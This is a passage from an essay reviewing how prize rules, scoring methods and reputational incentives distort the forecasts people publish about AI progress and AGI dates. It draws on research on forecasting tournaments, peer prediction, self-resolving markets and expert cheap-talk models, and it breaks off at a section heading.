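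Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying each forecaster partly for the accuracy of the crowd. The payment has to be the score itself, though, because dividing a fixed pot by score makes forecasters compete with each other again. Organisers would therefore not know the total cost in advance.

### When only the top score wins

Suppose a rival reports 60% and the true chance is 60%. A forecaster who also reports 60% ties, and wins half the time if the organiser breaks ties at random. Reporting 61% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001 but beats the rival whenever the answer is Yes, which happens 60% of the time. The rival can reason the same way and move to 62%. Though both still think the chance is no higher than 60%, neither has a reason to stop until both report 100%.

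In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes the chance of Yes is 80% and another believes it is 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the answer is No, which they expect one time in five. If the first instead reports anything above 90%, they can expect to win four times in five.

Forecasters usually care about both accuracy and winning. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models someone who receives a proper score plus a bonus for beating a rival, and shows that this person should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Even a small bonus can be enough. Suppose a forecaster believes 60% and their rival reports 70%. An honest report wins 40% of the time, while a report just above 70% wins 60% of the time and worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01. Exaggerating is worthwhile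 if the forecaster values winning at more than 0.05 Brier points. Lichtendahl and Winkler add that exaggeration makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. They note that readers can correct for this if they know how far the forecasters exaggerate, but readers of AI forecasts rarely know that.

The usual contest, which *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) calls "Simple Max", adds up each entrant's scores over all the questions and gives the prize to the highest total. With several questions, this prize can make a forecaster who is behind exaggerate, and it can also make the leader copy a rival. Suppose the leader is 0.1 Brier points ahead with one question left, believes 75%, and can see that the only rival has reported 60%. If the leader also reports 60%, the lead stays at 0.1 and the leader wins whatever the answer is. If the leader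 reports 75% and the answer is No, the rival gains about 0.2 points on the leader and wins.

Some contestants plan this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, told the contest's host, Kaggle, that he had modelled each game and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament with prizes for the top three to estimate how much a forecaster gains by distorting forecasts. In a field of about 30, a forecaster who knew the exact distribution behind every question finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly. Distorting one forecast raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten or more questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

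Adding questions helps less if their answers depend on each other. Witkowski and colleagues point out that if every question is in effect a copy of the first, the extra questions provide no information about who is best, and no contest can reliably find that person. Questions about AI differ, but many depend on how fast AI progresses in general. A tournament with fifty questions about AI by 2030 could therefore behave like one with far fewer, and someone hoping to win it might do best by answering every question as if very fast progress, or very slow progress, were certain.

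### Drawing lots for the prize

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule, with no randomness, cannot make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Suppose there is one yes-or-no question and the rivals' reports are already set. Any report the forecaster makes will then win only on Yes, only on No, in both cases, or in neither. A forecaster can hold infinitely many probabilities, so many different reports must lead to the same result.

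Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score R that always lies between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score, forecaster i wins with probability

$$f_i=\frac1n+\frac1n\left(R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\right).$$

Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with their score relative to the others'. The chances always add up to one. Because the formula only subtracts the other forecasters' scores, forecasters maximise their chance of winning by reporting what they believe. The forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival at 90% now has a 50.5% chance by reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%.

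But skill barely affects who wins the lottery. Nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so among 100 forecasters even a perfect one wins at most 2% of the time, and someone whose score beats the others' average by 0.1 has a 1.1% chance instead of 1%. Sempere and Lawsen worry that such similar chances give people too little reason to work. The lottery also can't use the log score, because that score has no lower limit. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for a single question with two forecasters and under mild technical conditions, no truthful contest can pick the better forecaster more often than the lottery does.

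With many questions, organizers can improve on this by holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The probability that the best forecaster wins approaches 1 as the number of questions grows. But the proof assumes that the questions are independent and that forecasters think news about one has no bearing on another. An AI tournament would probably violate both assumptions, leaving organizers with the original lottery and its limit of 2/n.

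Some researchers aim only to keep reports close to beliefs. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) defines a contest as approximately truthful if any report more than a set distance from the forecaster's belief is always worse than some other report. If that distance is two percentage points, someone who believes 40% has no reason to report less than 38% or more than 42%. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) applies a similar standard to questions whose answers depend on each other.

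A lottery for money may not help if forecasters mainly want to rank first. Sempere and Lawsen note that the reputation a forecaster gains from a high rank can matter more than the prize, and that forecasters can choose which of their results to publicise.

### Copying the crowd

People who know little about a question have a reason to move towards the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen consider a platform that subtracts the others' average Brier score from each person's own, and gives zero to anyone who skips the question. They prove that a person who knows nothing about a question does better by entering the crowd's average than by skipping it.

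Suppose three forecasters report 20%, 40% and 60%, which average 40%. If the answer is Yes, they lose 0.387 on average and someone who enters 40% loses 0.36. If it is No, they lose 0.187 on average and the copier loses 0.16. The copier beats the average by 0.027 either way. For any n forecasts with average r̄,

$$\frac1n\sum_j(r_j-x)^2-(\bar r-x)^2=\frac1n\sum_j(r_j-\bar r)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the crowd's forecasts, which does not depend on the outcome x. Copying is therefore a guaranteed gain, and the gain is largest where forecasters disagree most, as they do about AGI. In the example, someone who had worked out that the true chance was 50% would expect to beat the average by 0.037, and the copier gets nearly three-quarters of that without doing any work.

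Someone who knows nothing about a question can honestly copy the crowd's forecast, since they probably should believe what the crowd believes. But copying harms the crowd's forecast. Sempere and Lawsen argue that it makes the forecast "sticky", because people who copy to pick up a few points seldom come back to update. Suppose ten active forecasters and thirty copiers all stand at 20%, and news moves the active ones to 50%. The average rises only to 27.5%, and the median stays at 20%. Anyone reading the crowd's number would think the news hardly mattered. New arrivals who copy it then add to the weight of the old view.

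Sempere and Lawsen do not think all copying is bad, because newcomers who start from the crowd's number and adjust it a little may improve it and become better forecasters by doing so. But one of them, who was then in Metaculus's top 50, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months just by entering the median on every question.

### What Metaculus tried

That estimate was for the old points system. Metaculus has since ranked people on one leaderboard by their average Peer score, so entering more questions no longer raises a person's rank by itself. Forecasters can still gain by copying the Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus explains that this median has a positive Peer score because it is less noisy and updated more often than most of the forecasts it combines. Anyone who keeps copying it therefore gets a positive score too.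 Averaging also gives good forecasters a reason to skip questions on which they have no special advantage.

Many tournament questions also begin with a hidden period, when nobody can see the Community Prediction. On some of them, Metaculus gives this period extra weight in coverage, the share of a question's life during which a person has a forecast standing. If the hidden period counts for half, someone who waits for the reveal can reach at most 50% coverage, even if the hidden period was short. Hiding the Community Prediction makes the early forecasts independent, but copying it becomes worthwhile after the reveal. If the hidden period counts for all of the coverage, though, forecasting later adds none. A hidden period also does little to keep forecasts independent on a question about AGI, because forecasters can read each other's predicted dates on blogs.

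For prizes, Metaculus since March 2024 has added up each person's Peer scores across the tournament and divided the money in proportion to the square of the total. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Squaring rewards people for forecasting every question and starting early, but it also rewards risk. Suppose a forecaster believes 70%, everyone else reports 60%, and the forecaster wants the largest expected squared total. The best report depends on their total from the other questions:

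| Total Peer score on the other questions | Best report for someone who believes 70% |
|---|---|
| +2,000 | 70.5% |
| +500 | 72% |
| 0 | 0.1% |

The result in the last row arises because a person at zero has nothing to lose, and an unlikely No would bring a larger Peer score than a likely Yes. Metaculus acknowledges that people near zero might win "a tiny bit of money" by exaggerating, but considers the rule effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters when a tournament has enough independent questions. The distortion is slight for them, since the forecaster at +500 gains only about 0.04% by reporting 72%. Metaculus also gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others in the tournament, which limits the problem with AI questions as long as the organisers can judge which questions depend on each other.

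### Paying for agreement

None of these scores can be calculated until a question resolves, and some AI questions will not resolve for decades. Organisers who do not want to wait can grade forecasters against one another, but simply paying them for agreeing fails.

Suppose forecasters start from a shared view of 50%, and each privately studies evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. A forecaster whose evidence points to Yes believes 70%. If their pay depends on how close they are to another forecaster's report, they have to predict that report. The other forecaster's evidence has a 58% chance of also pointing to Yes, which would lead an honest forecaster to report 70%, and a 42% chance of pointing to No, which would lead them to report 30%. The expected report is therefore 53%, which is also the best one to give. If everyone keeps adjusting this way, the reports return to 50%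 and no longer reflect the evidence. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, credit Waggoner and Chen with the general result that paying forecasters for agreement elicits only what they all already know.

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, corrects for this. In the example, the organiser asks each forecaster which way their evidence points. If the forecaster answers Yes, the organiser turns that into a 58% forecast that a colleague will also answer Yes, and grades it with a proper score. A forecaster whose evidence points to Yes believes there is a 58% chance that an honest colleague will answer Yes, so telling the truth gives the lowest expected loss if the colleague is honest. Under the Brier score, that loss is 0.244, compared with 0.269 for lying. The organiser must know how closely one person's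 evidence predicts another's, and the forecasters must start with the same view.

Honesty is not the only stable outcome. If everyone always answers Yes, each person loses only 0.176, so a group that ignores the evidence scores better than one that reports it. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, the most common remedy is to compare people's answers across many similar questions, so that agreeing regardless of the evidence scores lower than agreeing honestly. AGI will arrive only once, so there is no set of similar questions to compare. Srinivasan and colleagues also describe the experimental evidence for such methods as limited and mixed, with results that depend on details such as whether participants can gain by agreeing regardless of the evidence.

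### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) relies more on choosing the right people than on clever payments. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into teams that cannot communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The closer the prediction, the larger the prize. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the intuition that if everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

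Karger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They can guess zero without thinking, guess 100 million after a quick search, or do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. Any of the three answers is stable, because once everyone gives it, no one gains by changing theirs. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the serious modelling, and that it leads everyone to the same number, only 500 million is stable. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting truthfully when they know that enough participants are conscientious.

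They also offer a formal model in which forecasters care about the truth and about matching the others, and must spend resources to get better evidence. In the model, everyone reports what their own evidence shows, and a larger prize leads them to collect more of it. But the model assumes that forecasters begin with no idea of the answer, which is plainly untrue of AGI. Suppose the well-known consensus for AGI is 2040, one forecaster's evidence points to 2030, and each person's honest median lies halfway between the consensus and their own evidence. This forecaster's honest median is 2035. They should expect the other team's evidence to point to 2035 on average, which would put the other team's medians around 2037 or 2038. They can therefore expect the largest prize for reporting that later date instead of 2035, which looks like herding.

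Karger and colleagues respond by proposing large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a given piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, so a forecaster who finds it can safely use it. This works for documents that anyone might find, but less well for an unusual argument that a forecaster finds convincing and expects others to reject.

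Their first experiment tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, they asked 1,479 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, and analysed the answers of the 1,284 who passed quality checks. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. Another, under reciprocal scoring, competed for the same prizes for closeness to a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 with accuracy prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a broader measure that used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than accuracy prizes, at −0.51 against −0.61.

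The result shows that people work about as hard to match a good panel as to match the facts, at least when the facts will be known within a month. The study did not test whether this holds when nobody can check the panel for twenty years. The comparison group's incentive was also flawed, because only the five most accurate people won anything.

In their second experiment, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 predicting American Covid deaths under 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. We would expect such agreement if both teams were looking for the truth, but also if both were guessing the conventional view. The median forecast for 2020 without any new policy was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said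 they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of about 15%.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for using the method when feedback is slow and the stakes are extreme. The method has a weakness for updating that the experiments did not test. Forecasters gain from revising only as far as they expect the other team to revise. News that everyone has read will move both teams, but forecasters who think the other team will stick to its old numbers have an incentive to do the same.

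### Markets that settle themselves

A prediction market can also pay traders without knowing the answer, by using its own final price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, describe a market that closes at a time unknown to the traders and rewards those who moved the price towards where it ended. They raise the objection that traders would try to predict one another instead of the event. John Maynard Keynes described the stock market this way, comparing it to a beauty contest in which judges try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams reply that traders need something to coordinate on, and the question is the only thing all of them can see. They therefore expect traders to treat it as a real question and bet on the facts, much as investors mostly respond to a company's profits.

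Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams found that six participants traded similarly whether a market settled on events or on its own price, though they acknowledge that six people are too few for statistical conclusions. In a later experiment, reported in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij found that the two kinds of market were almost equally accurate on average. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical and compares a market that settles on its own price to a bubble with nothing underneath it. It also dismisses one apparent success, a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, because the traders had believed that real results would decide their pay. The organisers settled that market at its final prices because the replications were taking too long.

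Srinivasan and colleagues replaced the final price with a more careful design. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier report and enter their own. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last report stands in for the answer. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns the improvement they made on the report before theirs. If a forecaster moves the probability from q to q′ and the last report is r, they earn

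$$r\ln\frac{q'}{q}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q'}{1-q}.$$

Someone who moves the forecast from 30% to 40% earns 0.067 if the last report is 50% and loses 0.022 if it is 30%. An organiser who wants to score about 40 people and must pay the last ten flat fees would give the market a 2% chance of closing after each report.

The design depends on the martingale rule. If later forecasters are honest and trust an honest report, a forecaster's current belief is the best prediction of what those later forecasters will report once they know more. A forecaster might still gain by misleading the last person, because confident agreement pays better than uncertain agreement. The flat fees ensure that at least k more people report after anyone who earns a score, and their evidence outweighs any one person's influence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, for a large enough k, honest reporting is each person's best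 choice if they expect the others to be honest. The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same view, that each person's evidence carries some minimum amount of information, and that the pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer.

The design answers the beauty-contest objection better than reciprocal scoring does. Someone who repeats the previous report earns nothing, so a group that copies earns less than an honest group. But the design assumes that forecasters have independent evidence, and AI forecasters read the same test results and blog posts. If they all misread a report in the same way, the last forecaster would repeat the mistake and reward those who made it earlier. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the design with real people and called such tests the most important next step. The proof also allows each forecaster only one report, so it does not cover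 forecasters who revise their forecasts.

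## Models of reputation when an expert speaks more than once

Few public AI forecasters compete for prize money, but most earn a reputation, which brings readers, jobs and invitations to give advice. Each reader guesses how good a forecaster is from the published forecasts and what happened, without a fixed formula. Economists call this reputational cheap talk, because anyone can make a forecast freely and the audience cannot check the private evidence behind it.

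In the main models, an expert sees some evidence and publishes a forecast. The audience later learns the answer and updates its view of the expert's ability, allowing for how it expects experts to behave. The expert wants to look as able as possible and does not care what anyone does with the forecast. In most of these models, the expert does not report exactly what they believe.

### Copying the first speaker

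In Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 model, two experts speak in turn, and neither knows whether they are smart or mediocre (Valsecchi 2018, *Learning from Experts*). A smart expert's evidence is informative, while a mediocre expert's is noise. Two smart experts see the same evidence, so they are right or wrong together. In any other pair, one expert's evidence is unrelated to the other's mistakes.

Suppose half of all experts are smart, and a smart expert's evidence is right 80% of the time. If the audience expects honest reports, it will judge the second expert like this once the answer is out:

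| Second expert's forecast | Chance the audience gives to "smart" |
|---|---|
| Right, same as the first expert's | 65% |
| Right, different from the first expert's | 53% |
| Wrong, same as the first expert's | 46% |
| Wrong, different from the first expert's | 13% |

Suppose the first expert forecasts Yes but the second's own evidence points to No. Both experts are equally likely to be smart, so the second thinks Yes and No are equally likely. Reporting No gives the second expert an expected reputation of 33%, and repeating Yes gives 56%. The second expert therefore repeats Yes, because being wrong together does little harm to their reputation when good experts make the same mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein called this sharing the blame. An audience that understands this will ignore the second forecast, so everyone relies on the first expert's evidence, which is right only 65% of the time.

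Good AI forecasters read much the same evidence, so the assumption that they err together is plausible. But according to Valsecchi, the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in 2001 that experts who speak in a fixed order may herd, suppressing their own evidence, even when their errors are unrelated.

### Shading towards the consensus

A forecaster with nobody to copy can still move towards what the audience already believes. In the simplest case, the expert can answer only Yes or No. A result in Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* (2006) implies that if an average expert's evidence is right 70% of the time, the expert will report it honestly only when the public initially gives Yes a chance between 30% and 70%. If the public gives Yes an 80% chance, an expert whose evidence points to No still thinks Yes is 63% likely, and so answers Yes. In a laboratory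 experiment, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani's *Looking into Crystal Balls* found that people report more truthfully when the outcome is more uncertain.

Forecasting a date lets the forecaster distort a report by smaller amounts. In the earlier example, the forecaster's evidence points to 2030 and the consensus for AGI is 2040, so their honest forecast is halfway between, at 2035. An audience that expects honesty will infer from a forecast of 2035 that the evidence pointed to 2030. It will later judge the forecaster by how close 2030 came to the truth, since able forecasters' evidence falls closer. But the forecaster expects the truth to be around 2035, so they would look better if the audience thought their evidence had pointed to 2035. An honest forecaster with that evidence would have published mid-2037, so mid-2037 is the best date to publish for their reputation. The general rule in *The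 strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) is that the forecaster pretends the evidence pointed to what they now believe. Reciprocal scoring would also have led them to publish mid-2037, although the calculation here doesn't use anyone else's forecast.

Once the audience expects shading, it can work back from mid-2037 to 2030, and the forecaster has a reason to shade again. No stable outcome lets the audience recover the exact evidence. But in the model with dates, there is always a stable outcome in which the forecaster reveals only whether their evidence points earlier or later than the consensus. Such forecasts are right on average but leave out information, so wanting to look like a good forecaster makes a person's forecasts less informative.

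Forecasters who know they are skilled have less reason to shade their forecasts, since skilled people tend to hold more extreme views. If the audience expects them to report their best estimate rather than their raw evidence, they may even exaggerate that estimate to look skilled.

A contest for attention also favours exaggeration. If all the credit goes to whoever turns out closest, shared among those who tie, a forecaster weighs the chance of being right against the number of rivals who would share the credit. Few rivals publish dates far from 2040, so a more extreme date means sharing the credit with fewer people. With very many rivals and equally reliable evidence, the weight C that each forecaster puts on private evidence solves C² + C = 1, which makes it about 62% instead of the honest 50%. The forecaster in the example publishes late 2033. Readers who know about this competition can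 correct for the exaggeration.

The two motives produce different patterns over many settled questions. Outcomes tend to land nearer the consensus than the forecasts did if forecasters exaggerate, and further from it if they shade their forecasts towards the consensus and the audience takes those forecasts at face value. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) models both motives with a third, a bias towards a particular answer, which an AI forecaster that also campaigns or invests may well have.

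### Bold at first, stubborn later

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study a manager who repeatedly adjusts an investment as evidence about its profitability comes in. The manager knows their own ability and wants to look like a fast learner. The audience judges ability from the size of each change.

Honest forecasters show why this leads to trouble. Let everyone start with a consensus date of 2040 and a typical error of ten years. Each new piece of evidence has a typical error of ten years for a smart forecaster and twenty for a mediocre one. The average squared revision equals the fall in the forecaster's variance, much as in Augenblick and Rabin's movement test, which gives these typical revisions in years:

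| Revision | Smart forecaster | Mediocre forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Second | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Third | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Fourth | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Fifth | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Smart forecasters move further at first because they trust their evidence. By the third revision they move less, because they have already covered most of the distance. A big early revision therefore suggests talent, while a big late one suggests that the earlier evidence was poor. Someone who wants to look smart will exaggerate at the start and revise too little afterwards. Exaggerating early helps only because somebody else supplied the starting point, so the forecaster has no stake in it. That is true of a newcomer publishing a first AGI date, but not of a forecaster who has already published five.

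The prediction assumes that evidence arrives in pieces of similar quality, so that honest revisions shrink over time. AI forecasters can't count on this. For example, METR's findings in the autumn of 2026 may have justified a larger revision than anything in the previous year. An audience that expects revisions to shrink would take a justified large revision as evidence of earlier incompetence, and forecasters who fear this will anchor on their earlier forecasts.

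Established experts may also have more to lose. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who recommends either a safe option, which reveals nothing about their judgement, or a risky one, which can visibly fail. The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success exceeds L/(G + L), where G is the reputation they gain from a success and L the reputation they lose from a failure. A newcomer who would gain 2 or lose 2 needs a 50% chance, while an established expert who would gain 1 or lose 4 needs 80%. This threshold rises with reputation as long as L grows faster than G. An AGI date two years away is risky in this sense because everyone will soon see whether it was wrong, while a date in the 2050s is much safer for the forecaster.

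### Two forecasts and one reputation

Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, asks whether an expert should report as evidence arrives or once at the end, which is the question that matters most for a revisit schedule. In her model, an expert is either smart or mediocre and knows which. The expert receives two pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question and publishes a forecast after each. A client then makes a decision, the truth comes out, and the expert's next fee depends on how smart they seem. The second piece of evidence is better than the first for both types, and a smart expert's evidence is at least as good as a mediocre expert's at both dates. A mediocre expert's first piece is uninformative.

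Suppose a smart expert's two pieces of evidence are right 70% and 90% of the time, a mediocre expert's are right 50% and 60% of the time, and the two types are equally common. If the audience assumes that both reports are truthful, it reaches these conclusions once the answer is known:

| First and second forecast | Chance the audience gives to "smart" |
|---|---|
| Right, right | 68% |
| Wrong, right | 47% |
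| Right, wrong | 26% |
| Wrong, wrong | 13% |

Getting the final answer right matters most, but an expert who ends up right still scores 21 points lower if they started out wrong.

The interesting case is an expert whose second piece of evidence contradicts the first. A smart expert gives the newer evidence a 79% chance of being right, and a mediocre expert gives it 60%. If they revise, they will turn out to be either wrong then right, or right then wrong. If they repeat the first forecast, they will be right twice or wrong twice. Their expected rewards depend on how the market pays for reputation:

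| | Revise | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Smart, reward proportional to the chance of being smart | 0.430 | 0.243 |
| Mediocre, reward proportional to the chance of being smart | 0.388 | 0.349 |
| Smart, reward proportional to its square | 0.192 | 0.108 |
| Mediocre, reward proportional to its square | 0.162 | 0.194 |

When the reward is proportional to reputation, both types of expert revise their forecasts. When the reward is squared, the few experts whom everyone thinks brilliant earn far more than the merely respectable. Repeating the first forecast then becomes an attractive gamble for a mediocre expert, since it offers a 40% chance of looking right all along. The smart expert has better information and still revises. Li derives this kind of reward from the client's problem, since a client who will act only on very reliable advice gets much more value from an expert who is almost certainly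 smart than from one who might be.

The table is only the first step of the argument, because it assumes that the audience takes every report as truthful. An audience that knows some mediocre experts repeat themselves will be less impressed by an unchanged forecast and more impressed by a changed one, which reduces the reward for repeating. With the squared reward, smart experts always revise after contradictory evidence, while mediocre experts repeat their first forecast about 11% of the time, the rate at which they do equally well by repeating or revising.

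Even a proportional reward can make experts stubborn if smart experts seldom need to change their minds. In one of Li's examples, only one expert in a thousand is smart. A smart expert's first piece of evidence is right 95% of the time, and the second is always right. A mediocre expert's first piece of evidence is worthless, but the second is right 90% of the time. When the two conflict, mediocre experts still repeat their first forecast half the time, because changing it would almost rule out that they are smart. Their final forecasts are therefore right 70% of the time instead of 90%. A reader who knew this would give a changed forecast a 90% chance of being right and an unchanged one 63%.

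Everything so far assumes that smart experts improve faster, in the sense that they trust their newer evidence more when it contradicts the old. If the reverse is true, the outcome can be worse. Suppose a smart expert's evidence is right 90% and then 92% of the time, while the mediocre expert's is still right 50% and then 60% of the time. When the old and new evidence conflict, the new evidence has only a 56% chance of being right for the smart expert, compared with 60% for the mediocre one. The smart expert then prefers to stand by an excellent first forecast, mediocre experts have to do the same to imitate them, and the audience learns nothing from the second report. An AI forecaster who judged the field well years ago and has only slightly better evidence today is in a similar position.

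An audience may also have to judge an expert before it knows the answer. In the example with the squared reward, it gives an expert who kept the same forecast a 54% chance of being smart, and one who changed it 43%. Changing becomes the better sign if rewards are steep enough for mediocre experts to repeat their first forecast more than 32% of the time after a conflict. In this example, that takes a reward proportional to roughly the fifth power of the chance of being smart. Mediocre experts then stick to their first forecasts even though the audience slightly favours people who change theirs, because they are gambling on being right twice.

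### One report or several

A client could avoid stubbornness by asking for only one forecast, at the end. With no earlier forecast to be consistent with, the expert would report the second piece of evidence truthfully, but the client would lose the first piece. In the worked example, a single final forecast is right 75% of the time, and the client can't tell the stronger forecasts from the weaker ones. Two truthful forecasts in sequence give the client more information. If they agree, they are right 80% of the time, and if they differ, the later one is right 68% of the time.

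With the squared reward, some mediocre experts repeat their first forecast, and these figures become 78% and 68%. Final forecasts are right 74.5% of the time overall, slightly less often than a single forecast would be, so a client who only needs the more likely answer does better with one report. A client who will act only when at least 77% sure should ask for two, because an unchanged forecast can make the client that sure and a single report never does.

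Li reaches the same conclusions in general. One final report is better when sequential reporting would lead everyone to repeat the first forecast, or when almost all experts are mediocre and stubborn, as in the one-in-a-thousand example. Sequential reports are better when experts would report both forecasts truthfully, or when the client needs a very precise estimate and smart experts are not too rare.

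Asking for both forecasts at the end does not combine the advantages, because by then the expert knows both pieces of evidence and can claim to have believed the second forecast all along, to look both accurate and consistent. The early forecast is useful only if the expert committed to it early. A forecaster who says in 2026 that they expected this in 2024 gives readers much less information than one who published the forecast in 2024. This is a good argument for a revisit schedule with dated entries that cannot be changed.

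Li also notes that requiring only a final report may not work if the client cannot prevent experts from volunteering early statements. AI forecasters make such statements in interviews and posts between official updates. Li warns, too, that demanding very early reports may lead mediocre experts to commit themselves too soon. A third report can encourage honesty, because an expert who misreports the second piece of evidence may have to misreport the third as well, and so risks being wrong three times. But if smart experts' evidence improves much more in the last round than mediocre experts' does, mediocre experts may misreport more at first, because they can still change their minds later.

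### When to show a colleague's forecast

Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, builds on Li's model by adding a second expert. Each expert publishes a first forecast, receives a second piece of evidence and publishes a final forecast. Before the final forecasts, a platform may show one expert the other's first forecast. The client eventually sees every forecast, including any the platform hid from an expert.

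A colleague's agreement can discourage honest updating. An expert whose new evidence contradicts their first forecast can gain by sticking to it, and this looks safer if a colleague made the same forecast. In Lukyanov's main example, 40% of experts are smart. Smart experts' first piece of evidence is right 82.5% of the time and their second 95%, compared with 55% and 62.5% for mediocre experts. Learning that the colleague agreed nearly doubles the odds that one's first forecast was right, and makes a mediocre expert more likely to ignore the new evidence.

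Lukyanov's solution is to show some agreements and no disagreements. The expert knows the rule, so hearing nothing is mild evidence that the colleague disagreed. In the example, the platform should show about 71% of agreements. Silence then multiplies the odds on the first forecast by about 0.7, which is just enough for a mediocre expert to follow the new evidence. Showing more agreements would not improve what experts do after silence, and it would give more of them a reason to persist. The platform cannot show every agreement, because the expert would then know that silence meant disagreement. With two colleagues, the platform doesn't need to randomise. It can send a confirmation only when both agree with the expert, so silence means that one or both disagreed.

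Clients choose correctly 79.2% of the time under the best policy and 78.9% when the expert sees everything, a gain of only about three correct decisions per thousand. The gain over showing nothing is more than ten per thousand. Its size also depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. If overlooking an event is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the client does better when the platform shows nothing than under the policy that gets the most answers right.

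The ranking changes again if experts care only about the accuracy of their own final forecast, with complete secrecy best and full disclosure worst. A mediocre expert who sees a colleague agree with their first forecast may sensibly keep it despite weak new evidence against it, since the two opinions outweigh that evidence. But the client already has the colleague's forecast and wanted the new evidence.

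Lukyanov compares his proposal with the hidden period on many Metaculus questions, but his result covers only yes-or-no forecasts, and he says probability scores would need a separate analysis. His experts also have independent evidence, which AI forecasters often lack. Only a panel or platform that collects forecasts privately could try his policy.

### An answer that may be years away

In most of these models, the audience learns the truth soon enough for the expert to care about it. For AGI forecasts that may take a decade, and the delay can reverse Li's result. In the worked example with a proportional reward, both smart and mediocre experts revised. But if the audience hasn't yet seen the answer and expects honest reports, it puts the chance that an expert is smart at 57% if they kept the same forecast and 40% if they changed it. If an expert's career depends partly on this early impression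 and partly on the final judgement, a smart expert will revise after contradictory evidence only if the final judgement counts for at least 47% of the total, and a mediocre expert only if it counts for at least 81%. If readers, funders and employers mostly judge AGI forecasters long before anyone can know the answer, even good forecasters have reason to anchor on their earlier forecasts.

*Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) studies how the timing of a prediction affects an analyst's reputation, meaning the probability that the analyst is an expert. An expert may privately learn the answer at some point, while a quack never does, and either can make one prediction at any time. Quacks guess often enough to make any prediction slightly suspicious, so speaking lowers an analyst's reputation at first and silence slowly raises it. Suppose there are two periods,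 experts and quacks are equally common, and an expert who doesn't yet know the answer has a 50% chance of learning it each period. Suppose also that the analyst's reward in each period is the square of the odds that they are an expert. Predicting in the first period then lowers the analyst's reputation from 50% to 49%, while silence raises it to 51%, and to 56% if it lasts through both periods. A prediction that proves right raises reputation to 66% if made in the first period and 64% if made in the second, while a wrong prediction reduces it to zero.

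In the model, analysts make predictions only because the market rewards its stars so well. If rewards rise less steeply, the model allows predictions on only one fixed date. For AGI forecasters, silence or vagueness brings an immediate benefit, while the reward for a correct prediction may be ten years away. The model does not cover revisions, since each analyst predicts once. But it suggests that scheduled check-ins have one benefit, because someone who has promised a number every quarter can't improve their standing by going quiet when the evidence becomes awkward.

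Forecasters can let the audience judge their ability sooner by publishing short-term predictions, such as next year's benchmark results, alongside their AGI dates. This helps only if skill at predicting benchmarks carries over to predicting AGI dates.

### Reasons as well as numbers

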